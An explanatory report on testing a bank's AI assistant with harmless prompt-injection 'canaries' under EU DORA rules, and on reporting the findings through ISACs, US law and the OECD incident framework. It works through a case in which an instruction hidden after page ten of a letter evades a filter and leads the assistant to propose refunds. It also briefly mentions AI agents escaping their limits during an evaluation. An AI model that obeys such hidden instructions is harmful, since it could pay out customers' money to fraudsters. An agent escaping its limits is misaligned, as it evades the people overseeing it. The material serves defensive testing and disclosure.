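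A human leader can suspend a DORA test because the testers are people the leader can reach by phone. A phone call is too slow a way to stop a program that sends canaries at night, because a fault could repeat many times before morning.

The technical standards also call for "scope and date kill switches", which presumably stop the testers' tools from working on other systems or after an agreed date. The bank could give its sending program a permit that expires each month unless a member of the control team renews it, so that a forgotten program would stop by itself. The register entries should not expire with the permit.

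The control team is also worth copying. When a canary alert reaches a fraud analyst, someone on duty needs to know it is a test and have the authority to step in. Two or three people with access to the register could take turns being on duty.

If the filter catches every canary, none reaches the assistant, and a fault in the refund tool's checks can go unnoticed. The bank can apply the idea of a leg-up by sending some canaries in behind the filter. It can record their results separately, because they test only the later defences.

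### A secret exercise and a daily check

If a bank is tested exactly every three years and each attack phase lasts 12 weeks, testers are attacking it about 8% of the time. If the filter stops running the day after they leave, the next attack phase starts 144 weeks later. The yearly tests might reveal the fault sooner, but ten canaries a day would probably reveal it within a day.

The bank couldn't replace its DORA test with canaries, even if the law allowed it, because a canary only repeats an attack that somebody at the bank has already imagined. Skilled testers spend weeks looking for a route nobody has thought of, and they may combine a weakness in the assistant with a stolen password and a gullible employee.

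The two work well together, however. After the replay, the bank knows which attacks succeeded. It can turn the relevant ones into canaries with harmless payloads and send them regularly once it has repaired the weaknesses. DORA already requires firms to have methods for checking that they have fully dealt with every weakness a test reveals. A canary can keep checking after the repair in case a software update brings the weakness back.

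Canaries might also count towards the bank's ordinary testing programme. This seems a reasonable reading because DORA's list of suitable methods is open-ended and includes scenario-based tests, but a supervisor could disagree. DORA would then require independent people, inside or outside the firm, to carry out the tests, so the engineers who maintain the filter couldn't be the ones who write and judge the canaries.

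In a DORA test, the blue team learns about the test when the attack phase ends. The bank's canaries continue indefinitely, so analysts will eventually hear about them. It is simpler to tell analysts that the canary programme exists and conceal only which alerts belong to it, as airports do with fictional threats.

### Whether the tests include AI systems

DORA and its technical standards cover all the technology behind a critical function and do not exclude AI systems, so the bank's assistant belongs in the scope document if payments depend on it. The standards also require the intelligence report to consider technological trends. A prompt injection could be an ordinary scenario if the provider finds that fraudsters use it against banks. Otherwise, it could be the one scenario allowed to cover a possible future attack.

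Supervisors' recent statements are mostly about criminals who use AI to attack ordinary systems. The chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board wrote to the heads of significant banks on July 7 (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The letter warns that AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed, and it asks each bank for an action plan by October 31, 2026. It recommends exercises that simulate fast, large-scale attacks but doesn't mention threat-led penetration testing.

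*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July 31 statement by the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and securities markets, tells firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including AI components. Firms need this inventory before they can test those components, because a bank can't include an AI assistant in a test if the people who set the scope don't know about it. The statement also suggests that firms run resilience tests with AI-assisted attackers and that their own red teams use AI.

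The ESAs warn that periodic checks such as annual penetration tests may no longer be enough, since attackers can exploit the gaps between them. They suggest testing more often and moving towards continuous monitoring where possible. This supports the case for canary inputs only indirectly, because the suggestions are examples, not new requirements, and they respond to the speed of attackers. The bank's assistant can also change between tests, which gives the bank a second reason to test more often.

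Neither document reports whether testers have attacked an AI system in a DORA test. Such tests may well have happened without public knowledge, because the standards forbid testers to disclose results without authorisation. The legal route is clear enough, but neither document gives banks an example of how to choose flags or leg-ups for an AI assistant.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

The bank's assistant runs on another company's model. Under DORA, the bank must identify the systems behind its critical functions, even if it has outsourced them. If a test includes a supplier, the bank must ensure the supplier takes part, and the bank remains fully responsible for following the rules. The bank needs to secure the supplier's participation in its contract well before the notification arrives, since six months is a short time to negotiate with a large AI company.

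DORA allows a pooled test if a supplier's participation in a bank's test would probably harm the quality or security of its service to customers outside the financial sector, or the confidentiality of their data. This is the situation of an AI company whose model also serves hospitals and shops. The bank and the supplier can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an external tester itself. Several financial firms take part in the test, and one of them directs it.

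A pooled test counts as a threat-led test for every participating firm. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems that support those firms. Each firm still does its own risk assessment, and the firm in charge also assesses the risks of testing several firms together. A joint test is a separate arrangement for firms that belong to one group and share systems, or that use the same technology provider within a group.

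When using canaries, the bank should distinguish between attacks on its assistant and attacks on the supplier. A hidden instruction in a customer letter reaches the supplier's model as ordinary text and tests how the bank's assistant handles it. Trying to overload the supplier's servers or read data belonging to the supplier's other customers would be an attack on the supplier, and the bank's control over its own assistant doesn't give it the right to do that.

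Even the hidden instruction may look like misuse to the supplier. The bank should get written permission that specifies the accounts it will use, the kinds of payload, the maximum rate, a contact on each side and how long the supplier keeps the text. If the supplier refuses, the bank can still test part of its system by feeding a made-up refund proposal into the refund tool without involving the model.

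DORA also provides a way to warn the supplier without spoiling the test. The control team can include some of the supplier's staff, while the supplier's defenders belong to the blue team and don't know about the test. The bank could likewise tell one named person at the AI company about its canaries. That person could stop the company from suspending the bank's account, and the company's other staff and filters would treat the canaries like any other text.

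Several banks could pool their canaries as well. The routing error at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests at first. At that rate, one bank sending ten canaries a day would have needed more than five weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five banks sending ten each would have needed about eight days, if the fault affected them all equally and they compared results. They would also have to agree on how to tell a fault at the supplier from a fault at one bank.

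### The AI Act's rules for trials before release

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for testing high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, in real-world conditions before their developers put them on the market or into service. It doesn't cover canaries in the bank's assistant, which is already serving customers. It would apply if the bank developed a credit-scoring system and wanted to test it on real loan applicants before putting it into service.

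The applicants would have to give informed consent. According to the Act's preamble (European Union, 2024), competent people should oversee such a trial, and it should be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. A bank that wrongly refused someone a loan during the trial would therefore need a way to undo the refusal. If participants withdraw their consent, the tester should delete their personal data.

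The consent rule is compatible with DORA's secrecy rule because they cover different people. Consent is for people such as loan applicants, who may suffer from a bad decision and can be told about the trial without changing the score that the system calculates. Secrecy applies to the blue team, whose members are doing their normal job, because telling them about the attack would change the result.

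A canary normally has a fictional customer, so nobody needs to consent, but the bank does need permission to build canaries from real customers' letters. The rule about reversible decisions is useful in either case, because a canary may affect a real customer by mistake, for example if the assistant finds it while searching old complaints. The bank should then be able to identify the affected answer and correct it.

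The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed these rules when it took effect on July 27, 2026. It opened Article 60 to high-risk AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and added Article 60a, which lets member states set up their own trial schemes for AI in certain other products, including machinery. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the changes the first formal amendments to the AI Act.

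The amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 60 has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled, so a developer can use it to test a system more than a year before the requirements apply.

One of the July changes limits which payloads an operator can use. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. An operator of an image generator has good reason to test those safeguards, but the payload would not be harmless, because a failed safeguard would let the system create a prohibited image. The preamble to the European Union's amendments says that the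 ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming where national law provides a defence for it. The operator has to find out whether national law provides one before sending anything. For a routine check of the live system, a safer payload would be a request that the same safeguard should block but whose result would be legal.

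## Reporting a finding to a sector information-sharing body

If a canary reveals a weakness in the invented bank's assistant, other banks may share it, especially if they use the same model or injection filter. The bank can warn them through its sector's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Financial firms have FS-ISAC, healthcare organisations have Health-ISAC, and technology companies have IT-ISAC.

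### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs are private organisations. A member reports something it has noticed, such as a new kind of fraudulent email or a flaw in a product. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with what other members have seen, and send out a warning. Members can usually ask the analysts to leave their name out, since few banks would volunteer a weakness if their competitors could see whose it was.

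An ISAC can also warn the government, though it may not do so in time. In May 2000, a financial sector information-sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, uses the episode to show how legal risk can deter companies from reporting weaknesses. At the time, a company that reported one could expose trade secrets, attract antitrust investigators or be sued by its shareholders.

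IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI threats as a frequent topic in the organisation's committees and says IT-ISAC has separate forums for them. IT-ISAC also exchanges information with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. The article is about attackers and doesn't mention findings from members' tests of their own AI systems.

### Who may read the report

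Before the bank sends the report, it has to decide how widely recipients may share it. Security teams mostly use the labels in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a short standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | When the bank might use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting | In a call with the ISAC's analysts before the bank has repaired its own filter |
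| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | While other banks are still checking their filters |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | When some members run security for smaller banks |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partners in the same community, but not on public channels | When most members have had time to make repairs |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | For general advice that would not help an attacker |

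TLP:AMBER lets a recipient share the report with its clients, meaning organisations that receive security services from it, but not with the AI company that supplies it. To share the report more widely, the recipient has to ask the reporting bank for permission. Another bank that discovered the same weakness would therefore have to ask before forwarding the report to its own supplier, which could delay a repair. The reporting bank can avoid this delay by giving permission in the report.

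If the sender of a TLP:GREEN report doesn't define the community it can be shared with, recipients should assume the community means everyone who works in cybersecurity and defence. A bank that wants to limit sharing to members of the ISAC has to say so in writing.

The protocol depends on trust. It is not a formal classification scheme, and its labels have no effect on freedom-of-information laws.

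### What the bank's report contains

Suppose a canary hides its refund instruction on page 14 of a long complaint letter. The assistant proposes the refund, and the filter raises no alert. The refund tool recognises the canary and records the proposal without paying the refund. The bank's engineers then discover that the filter reads only the first ten pages of a document.

To find out how serious this is, the bank writes 12 different instructions and hides each one late in five long letters. It sends the resulting 60 canaries over two days. The filter misses all 60, and the assistant proposes a refund in nine cases.

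The report should include both numbers. The first shows members with the same filter that they have no protection after page ten. The second measures how this bank's assistant behaves once the filter has failed, and an assistant with another model or system prompt might do much better or worse. All 60 canaries are misses by the bank's own definition, because the expected result included an alert.

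| Item | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Origin | Result of our own test on a live system; weakness confirmed, no real attack known |
| System type | Customer service assistant built on a large language model, which reads uploaded documents and can propose refunds |
| Attack class | Prompt injection through an uploaded document |
| Conditions | Instruction placed after page ten; filter read only the first ten pages |
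| Miss rate | No alert in 60 of 60 canaries; refund proposed in 9 of 60 (15%); 12 different instructions, five letters each |
| Effects | No payment made and no customer affected |
| Fix | Filter now reads the whole document in sections; it then caught 60 of 60 new canaries |
| How to check your own system | Put a harmless instruction late in a long document and see whether an alert follows |
| Sharing level | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with permission to inform your own filter and model suppliers |

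The report includes the number of different instructions because similar canaries provide less evidence than independent ones. The bank should also write that the filter caught 60 of 60, rather than just that it works, because even 60 independent trials without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 5%.

Before the bank can write "no real attack known", it should search the long documents that customers have uploaded since it installed the filter. If it finds a real hidden instruction, it should report that separately as an incident. A 2022 US law will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the government, but the rule setting out the details was still under White House review in late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

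### What the bank leaves out

The bank's report omits the marker (the test account number) and anything about how the register works. A fraudster who knew these details could try to make a real attack look like one of the bank's tests.

The report also leaves out the exact payload, because a leak would give attackers a tested text. Well-meaning readers might also add the sentence to a list of forbidden phrases and assume they had fixed the problem. The description of the conditions is enough for another bank to write its own canary, which will test its system better. If the filter's supplier needs the original text to reproduce the fault, the reporting bank can send it directly.

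The report should not contain customer data either. This is easy to ensure if the canaries used invented customers. If the bank built them from real letters, someone should check that no names or account details remain in the examples or attached log files.

Deciding whether to name the filter is harder, because the name could help both members and attackers identify the problem faster. The bank can first tell the supplier and agree on a date for naming the product. Until then, members can use the check in the table, which works with any filter.

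### Why the report needs a test label

A test report that loses its label can cause the same confusion as Nasdaq's test prices. If a member records the 60 canaries as 60 attacks, the sector's statistics will show a rise in fraud that never happened. Analysts at other banks may search their logs for the attackers, or even block the internet address the canaries came from, which belongs to the testing bank.

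The Traffic Light Protocol has no label for tests, so the bank should put "test result" in the title and repeat it in the first line, since people often forward only an extract. The ISAC's database also needs a separate field for this label, so that a program that counts attacks can leave tests out.

The bank should send its finding as a written report for people to read, and keep the canary's technical traces out of automated feeds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs one such feed, Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes warning signs of attacks from machine to machine. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an indicator in this service as a technical sign that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. A canary's file name or internet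 address is a sign of none of these. The service also doesn't name the sender without the sender's consent, so a recipient puzzled by an entry couldn't simply ring the bank.

The label could also make readers dismiss the report because nobody really attacked the bank. The bank therefore states in the first row of its table that the attack was a test and that the weakness is real.

### What US law protects

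If the bank does business in the United States, its lawyers will probably ask about the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Many articles use "CISA" for both the Act and the agency.

*Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the US departments of homeland security and justice, explains how the Act protects companies that voluntarily share certain security information. When a company shares such information with an ISAC, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing, and the exchange doesn't count as an antitrust violation. If the ISAC passes the information to the government, agencies may not release it under freedom-of-information laws or use it for enforcement against a company's lawful activities, and the company keeps its trade secret protection.

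The Act protects the bank's report only if the bank shares it to protect a system from a threat or vulnerability, guards the information against unauthorised access, and removes personal information that it knows about and that isn't directly related to the threat. Each transfer counts separately, so an ISAC that forwards the report must meet the same conditions. A report that falls outside the Act is not illegal for that reason.

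### Whether a test finding counts

The Act covers two kinds of information: cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or a vulnerability, and the bank's repair to its filter fits that description.

The legal definition of a "cyber threat indicator" doesn't require a real attacker. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, an indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. According to DHS and DOJ guidance, a vulnerability can be any feature of software or of a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, even if it has caused no harm. The guidance's examples include a researcher sharing a technique she discovered for getting into an industrial control system and a software publisher sharing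 a flaw in its own product, neither of which involves an attack.

The bank's finding seems to fit, because its filter is a security control and placing an instruction after page ten defeats it. The argument would be weaker if the bank had no filter and the assistant had only ignored a line in its system prompt, because the bank would have to argue that such a line is a security control.

The canary is probably not a threat in the legal sense, because the guidance excludes authorised activities from the definition and the bank authorised its own test. This is another reason for the report to describe the weakness rather than the test traffic. The definition also excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service, so a customer persuading the assistant to write a school essay would not count as a cybersecurity threat.

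The protection covers only what is needed to describe the weakness. The page limit and the miss rates probably qualify, because other banks need them to recognise the problem and judge how serious it is. Under the guidance, background information qualifies on the same condition. A report that every canary passed is less likely to qualify, since it describes no vulnerability. It might count as critical infrastructure information, a category in the US Code that explicitly includes the results of security testing. But that category belongs to a separate scheme, under a 2002 law, for information that companies give to the government.

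This reading is plausible but uncertain, because the Act predates today's AI systems and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, doesn't specifically address AI. The guidance has no force of law, and CNAS points out that its November 2025 update doesn't mention AI. Companies therefore don't know which AI problems the Act covers, and some may decide to keep quiet. Experts consulted by the US Government Accountability Office named uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' summary of the office's November 20, 2026 report.

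### Two lapses and a deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. A funding bill then extended them to September 30, 2026, and another extended them to December 11.

Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act doesn't protect what they share then. The practical effect is hard to judge. A CNAS article quotes a legislative staffer who expected the flow of threat information to fall by perhaps 80% to 90% if the Act expired. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the article and heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing organisation, later said he had not seen much change despite the lack of a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. The staffer was guessing about a permanent end to the Act, while Daniel was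 describing a period of repeated short extensions, so they could both be right.

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not extended the Act beyond December 11. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the same section of the bill would also add a definition of AI and address companies' use of AI for cybersecurity. This could remove some of the uncertainty, though the provision on cybersecurity use seems to concern AI as a defensive tool, not weaknesses in an assistant like the bank's.

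The Senate is holding up long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any such renewal to include a free speech provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. Two other senators, one from each party, have proposed a ten-year extension without additions.

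The defence bill also faces problems unrelated to cybersecurity. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes fears that it could fail for the first time in decades over disputes about the war with Iran and the size of the budget. On December 3, the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would combine government funding with other measures, possibly including the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he hoped to publish the text that weekend.

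The Act could also get another short extension. Government funding also runs out on December 11, and the White House has suggested a temporary funding bill that could last until March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported on December 5 that Congressman Joe Courtney also expected an extension into March. Such a bill would help only if it included the Act, as September's did.

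The bank should check the Act's status on the day it sends the report. If the Act has lapsed, the contract between the ISAC and its members may still provide some protection. Waiting for Congress to renew the Act is a poor option, because other banks' filters would still stop scanning at page ten in the meantime. The bank can also send a shorter, anonymous warning first and the details later.

### CISA's AI playbook

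In January 2025, CISA published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide for companies that develop, sell or use AI. JCDC is the agency's programme for working with companies and other governments. CISA developed the playbook from two exercises, one of them about financial services, with more than 150 participants. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reports that CISA asks companies to share information about attacks on AI systems, suspicious behaviour, incidents and vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary. The playbook recommends the Traffic Light Protocol and mentions information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) as another way to share information.

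The bank's filter problem belongs there as a vulnerability. Canaries can also reveal problems that fall outside the playbook, which excludes fairness and ethics issues, and safety problems that endanger lives, health, property or the environment. For example, it would not cover a finding that the bank's assistant offered smaller refunds to customers with foreign names, or that a hospital's assistant recommended a dangerous dose without any attacker being involved.

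Some findings can be reported only in part. If a hidden instruction in a patient's document makes the hospital's assistant change a dose, the hospital can report how the instruction got through, which is a security matter, but the danger to the patient is excluded. A report that covers only the security half may not make clear to readers why the weakness matters. The workshop participant mentioned at the start, who didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, faced much the same problem.

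### Gold Eagle

In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group was apparently Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run together. AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws need repair first, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

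Gold Eagle is probably the wrong place to report most canary findings. It deals with flaws that AI has found in software, whereas the bank's engineers found a flaw in an AI system's defences. CISA tells people to keep submitting ordinary vulnerability reports through VINCE, its existing disclosure platform, and incidents have their own channels.

The answer could change if an automated attacker discovered the page limit on the bank's test copy and the filter was a commercial product that many companies use. The finding would then be an AI-discovered software flaw, and Gold Eagle could help the supplier and its customers coordinate the repair.

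Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. In a letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations warned that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without an extension of the Act. The associations were campaigning for an extension, but they attributed the claim that the programme depends on the Act to the administration.

### The White House task force

President Trump announced an AI task force in early October 2026. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which already does much of this work for cybersecurity, had no visible role in it.

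The task force met on November 12 to discuss reporting, including a national standard for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to the broadcaster CNA. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents escaping their limits, often weeks or months late. They disclosed some of these cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

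The task force also discussed how critical infrastructure companies, including banks, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences. This item concerns the bank more directly because the bank doesn't develop models. The 2015 Act already provides some of this protection when it is in force. The administration's statement described options under discussion, so for now the bank has no new protection to rely on.

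### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described it as a draft memo still circulating within the government. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he knew of no launch date, and the center does not appear to have launched publicly since.

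A private organisation with the same name already exists. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release from October, announces a body that belongs to an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida. The body calls itself a globally trusted platform, though it had only just launched. Anyone who plans to send a finding to "the AI-ISAC" should check which one they are writing to and its confidentiality rules.

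The private AI-ISAC was more than three months old when Andersen said in February that the government wanted to get its version right so that the industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported the remarks.

### Whether AI needs its own ISAC

IT-ISAC thinks the government doesn't need a new body. It regards AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malware. Existing ISACs look at all the threats to their members together and know how each sector works. The government already has trusted ways to send them intelligence about AI. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but the concern about duplication is reasonable, and Andersen shares it.

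The argument for a new body is that AI affects every sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government's AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It would probably let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about attacks or vulnerabilities in the models.

IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing fits criminals who use AI to write better emails, because each sector has to defend against those emails in its own way, but it fits attacks on AI systems less well. If a hospital and a bank use the same model, a new kind of hidden instruction may work against both. Each would report it to a different ISAC, and the model's developer might belong to neither. The National Council of ISACs can connect the two reports, but only if somebody notices that they describe the same weakness.

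A new AI-ISAC would also have limits. The bank's page-ten problem lies in a filter and matters because the assistant can propose refunds. Analysts at FS-ISAC would understand that risk sooner than specialists in language models, and they could reach the banks most likely to face it too. If the 60 canaries had shown a weakness in the model itself, the developer would need to know first, whichever ISAC the bank belonged to. The bank could report that weakness without waiting for an AI-ISAC, since it already has a contact at the supplier for its canary tests.

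## Reporting to the OECD: when a test finding counts as a hazard

An ISAC warns companies that may share a weakness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, collects cases of harm from AI so that governments can compare which kinds of system cause trouble. Under its definitions, the invented bank's page-ten finding is a hazard, because a real attack could have caused a loss. But the bank can't report it to the OECD yet, because the OECD takes its cases from the news.

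### Actual and potential harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, separate events that caused harm from events that could have. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
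- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, to communities or to the environment

Something of this kind is an AI hazard if it has caused no harm but "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses count as hazards.

| Term | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Serious AI incident | Someone dies, or the harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment is serious, or the disruption of infrastructure is both serious and irreversible |
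| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |

Under the explanatory notes, financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property. Use includes misuse, so a bank can't exclude a fraud on the grounds that nobody meant the assistant to work that way. Each country can decide what counts as serious, and several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

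### Three canary results

If the filter catches a canary and raises an alert, the result is neither an incident nor a hazard, and the bank has nothing to report. The test harms nobody and gives no reason to expect harm. The assistant may still be vulnerable to other attacks, but this test didn't show that.

The canaries hidden after page ten are harder to classify. The filter missed all 60, and the assistant proposed a refund in nine cases. The test itself could hardly have led to harm, because the money could only have gone to the bank's own account. But the OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events, and the live assistant's filter was ignoring most of a long letter. A fraudster could have used that weakness to steal money, so the bank should classify it as a hazard and describe the canaries as the evidence.

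The word "plausibly" has no numerical threshold, so the bank has to judge how likely a loss was. If every attempt had the same 15% chance of producing a refund proposal, independently of the others, a fraudster who sent ten letters would have had an 80% chance of getting at least one. The filter raised no alert, so nothing would have prompted the bank to block the account in the meantime. Small refunds also don't need human approval. If staff checked every refund, a loss would be less likely, and classifying the finding as a hazard would be more debatable.

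Suppose a canary letter left in the search index by mistake affects how the assistant handles a real customer's complaint about a €40 card fee. The assistant proposes a refund to the test account and tells the customer the money is on its way. The refund tool holds the payment, and the customer waits two weeks for the €40.

The held refund is probably an incident, because the customer was temporarily without the money and the OECD's definition sets no minimum loss. It doesn't matter that a test caused the harm. The definition covers harm during an AI system's development as well as its use, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI evaluation, also counts. If staff had noticed the held refund within minutes and paid the customer, the bank could reasonably have called it a near miss and therefore a hazard.

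### The 29 criteria

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form for describing such cases. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. It is meant to complement national reporting rules, and countries can make more of its criteria mandatory.

The OECD started with 88 criteria from four sources: its AI classification scheme, its product recall portal, its AI incident monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. It kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that covered other important details.

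| Group | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's role, submitter, date, country, supporting material, name of the system, organisations behind it |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, human rights, relevant OECD principles for AI |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
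| Data and input | 1 | Whether the training data played a part |
| AI model | 3 | Whether the model played a part, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and its highest level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

Seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The AI system's name, the date and the country are optional. A report can therefore be complete without identifying the product that failed. This makes reporting easier, but it also makes it harder to notice when two reports concern the same filter.

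### Filling in the form for the page-ten finding

The bank could complete the main fields like this. An asterisk marks a mandatory criterion.

| Criterion | The bank's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | Test result: injection filter ignored text after page ten | Nothing |
| Description* | Our own test of a live assistant; no alert in 60 of 60 canaries, refund proposed in 9; no payment made and no real attack known | The form has no fields for the number of trials or the miss rate |
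| AI system's role* | Contributing factor | "Failure to act" might describe the filter better, if the filter is itself an AI system |
| Submitter* | Security team of the organisation that provides the assistant | Whether readers of the report would see the bank's name |
| Supporting material* | Summary of the test log, without payloads or markers | How much evidence is enough |
| Severity* | Hazard | How likely a loss must be to count as plausible |
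| Type of harm* | Economic/property | No harm occurred, and the list has no "none" |
| Date of first known occurrence | Date of the first missed canary | The weakness began when the bank installed the filter |
| Business function | Customer service | Nothing |
| Critical infrastructure | Financial services | Whether a refund assistant is critical just because it belongs to a bank |
| Highest level of autonomy | High, since small refunds need no approval | Nothing, because the form asks for the maximum |
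| Action taken | Mitigation: the filter now reads the whole document | Nothing |
| Steps to reproduce | Put a harmless instruction late in a long document and check for an alert | Nothing |

Most of the difficulties arise because the form is written as if something has already gone wrong. The bank has to enter the harm it prevented in the field for type of harm, so a reader who looks only at that field could mistake it for a real loss. The severity field prevents this mistake if anyone counting cases of economic harm first uses it to separate hazards from incidents.

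None of the 29 criteria records whether a case came from a test, so the bank has to include that information in the title, as it did for the ISAC. A program that reads only the drop-down fields can't distinguish a canary finding from a fraud attempt that staff stopped at the last moment. Both are hazards, but the fraud attempt shows that criminals are already using the method. The OECD could solve this by adding a field for how the submitter discovered the problem.

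The bank should give only the general method under "steps to reproduce", as in its ISAC report. The OECD might publish the answer, so the bank should also wait to submit the form until other users of the filter have had time to repair it.

### How the Monitor collects its cases

The OECD's public collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that has run mostly without human readers since November 2024:

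1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The Monitor takes the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o classifies the rest from a summary.
3. The models then classify each article separately. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins.
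4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software compares the summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD acknowledges that the incidents and hazards it collects from news reports are probably only a subset of the total. According to its overview page *AI Incidents*, the main reason is that many incidents never become public. The OECD also doesn't check whether the news reports are accurate. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate case, so a story that returns to the news may be counted twice.

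Even the number of new cases is uncertain. The methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,133 cases in late June 2026 and about 19,011 by mid-November, an increase of about 21 a day. However, the OECD is also reclassifying older cases, which may have changed the total.

Some of the labels are plainly wrong. In June, the OECD's Monitor listed as hazards an AI system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools notice drowning swimmers and an app by Mexican students that predicts forest fires. Neither had harmed anyone. The machine-written explanation for the app was that it could plausibly lead to *preventing* an incident, which reverses the definition of a hazard. Because the hazard count includes some safety tools, it is an imperfect measure of danger.

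### Whether the bank can submit a case

When the OECD published the framework in 2025, it planned to let people submit cases directly to the Monitor. Its blog post about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes an open system for stakeholders from diverse backgrounds. In early December 2026, the methodology page still listed that system as under development.

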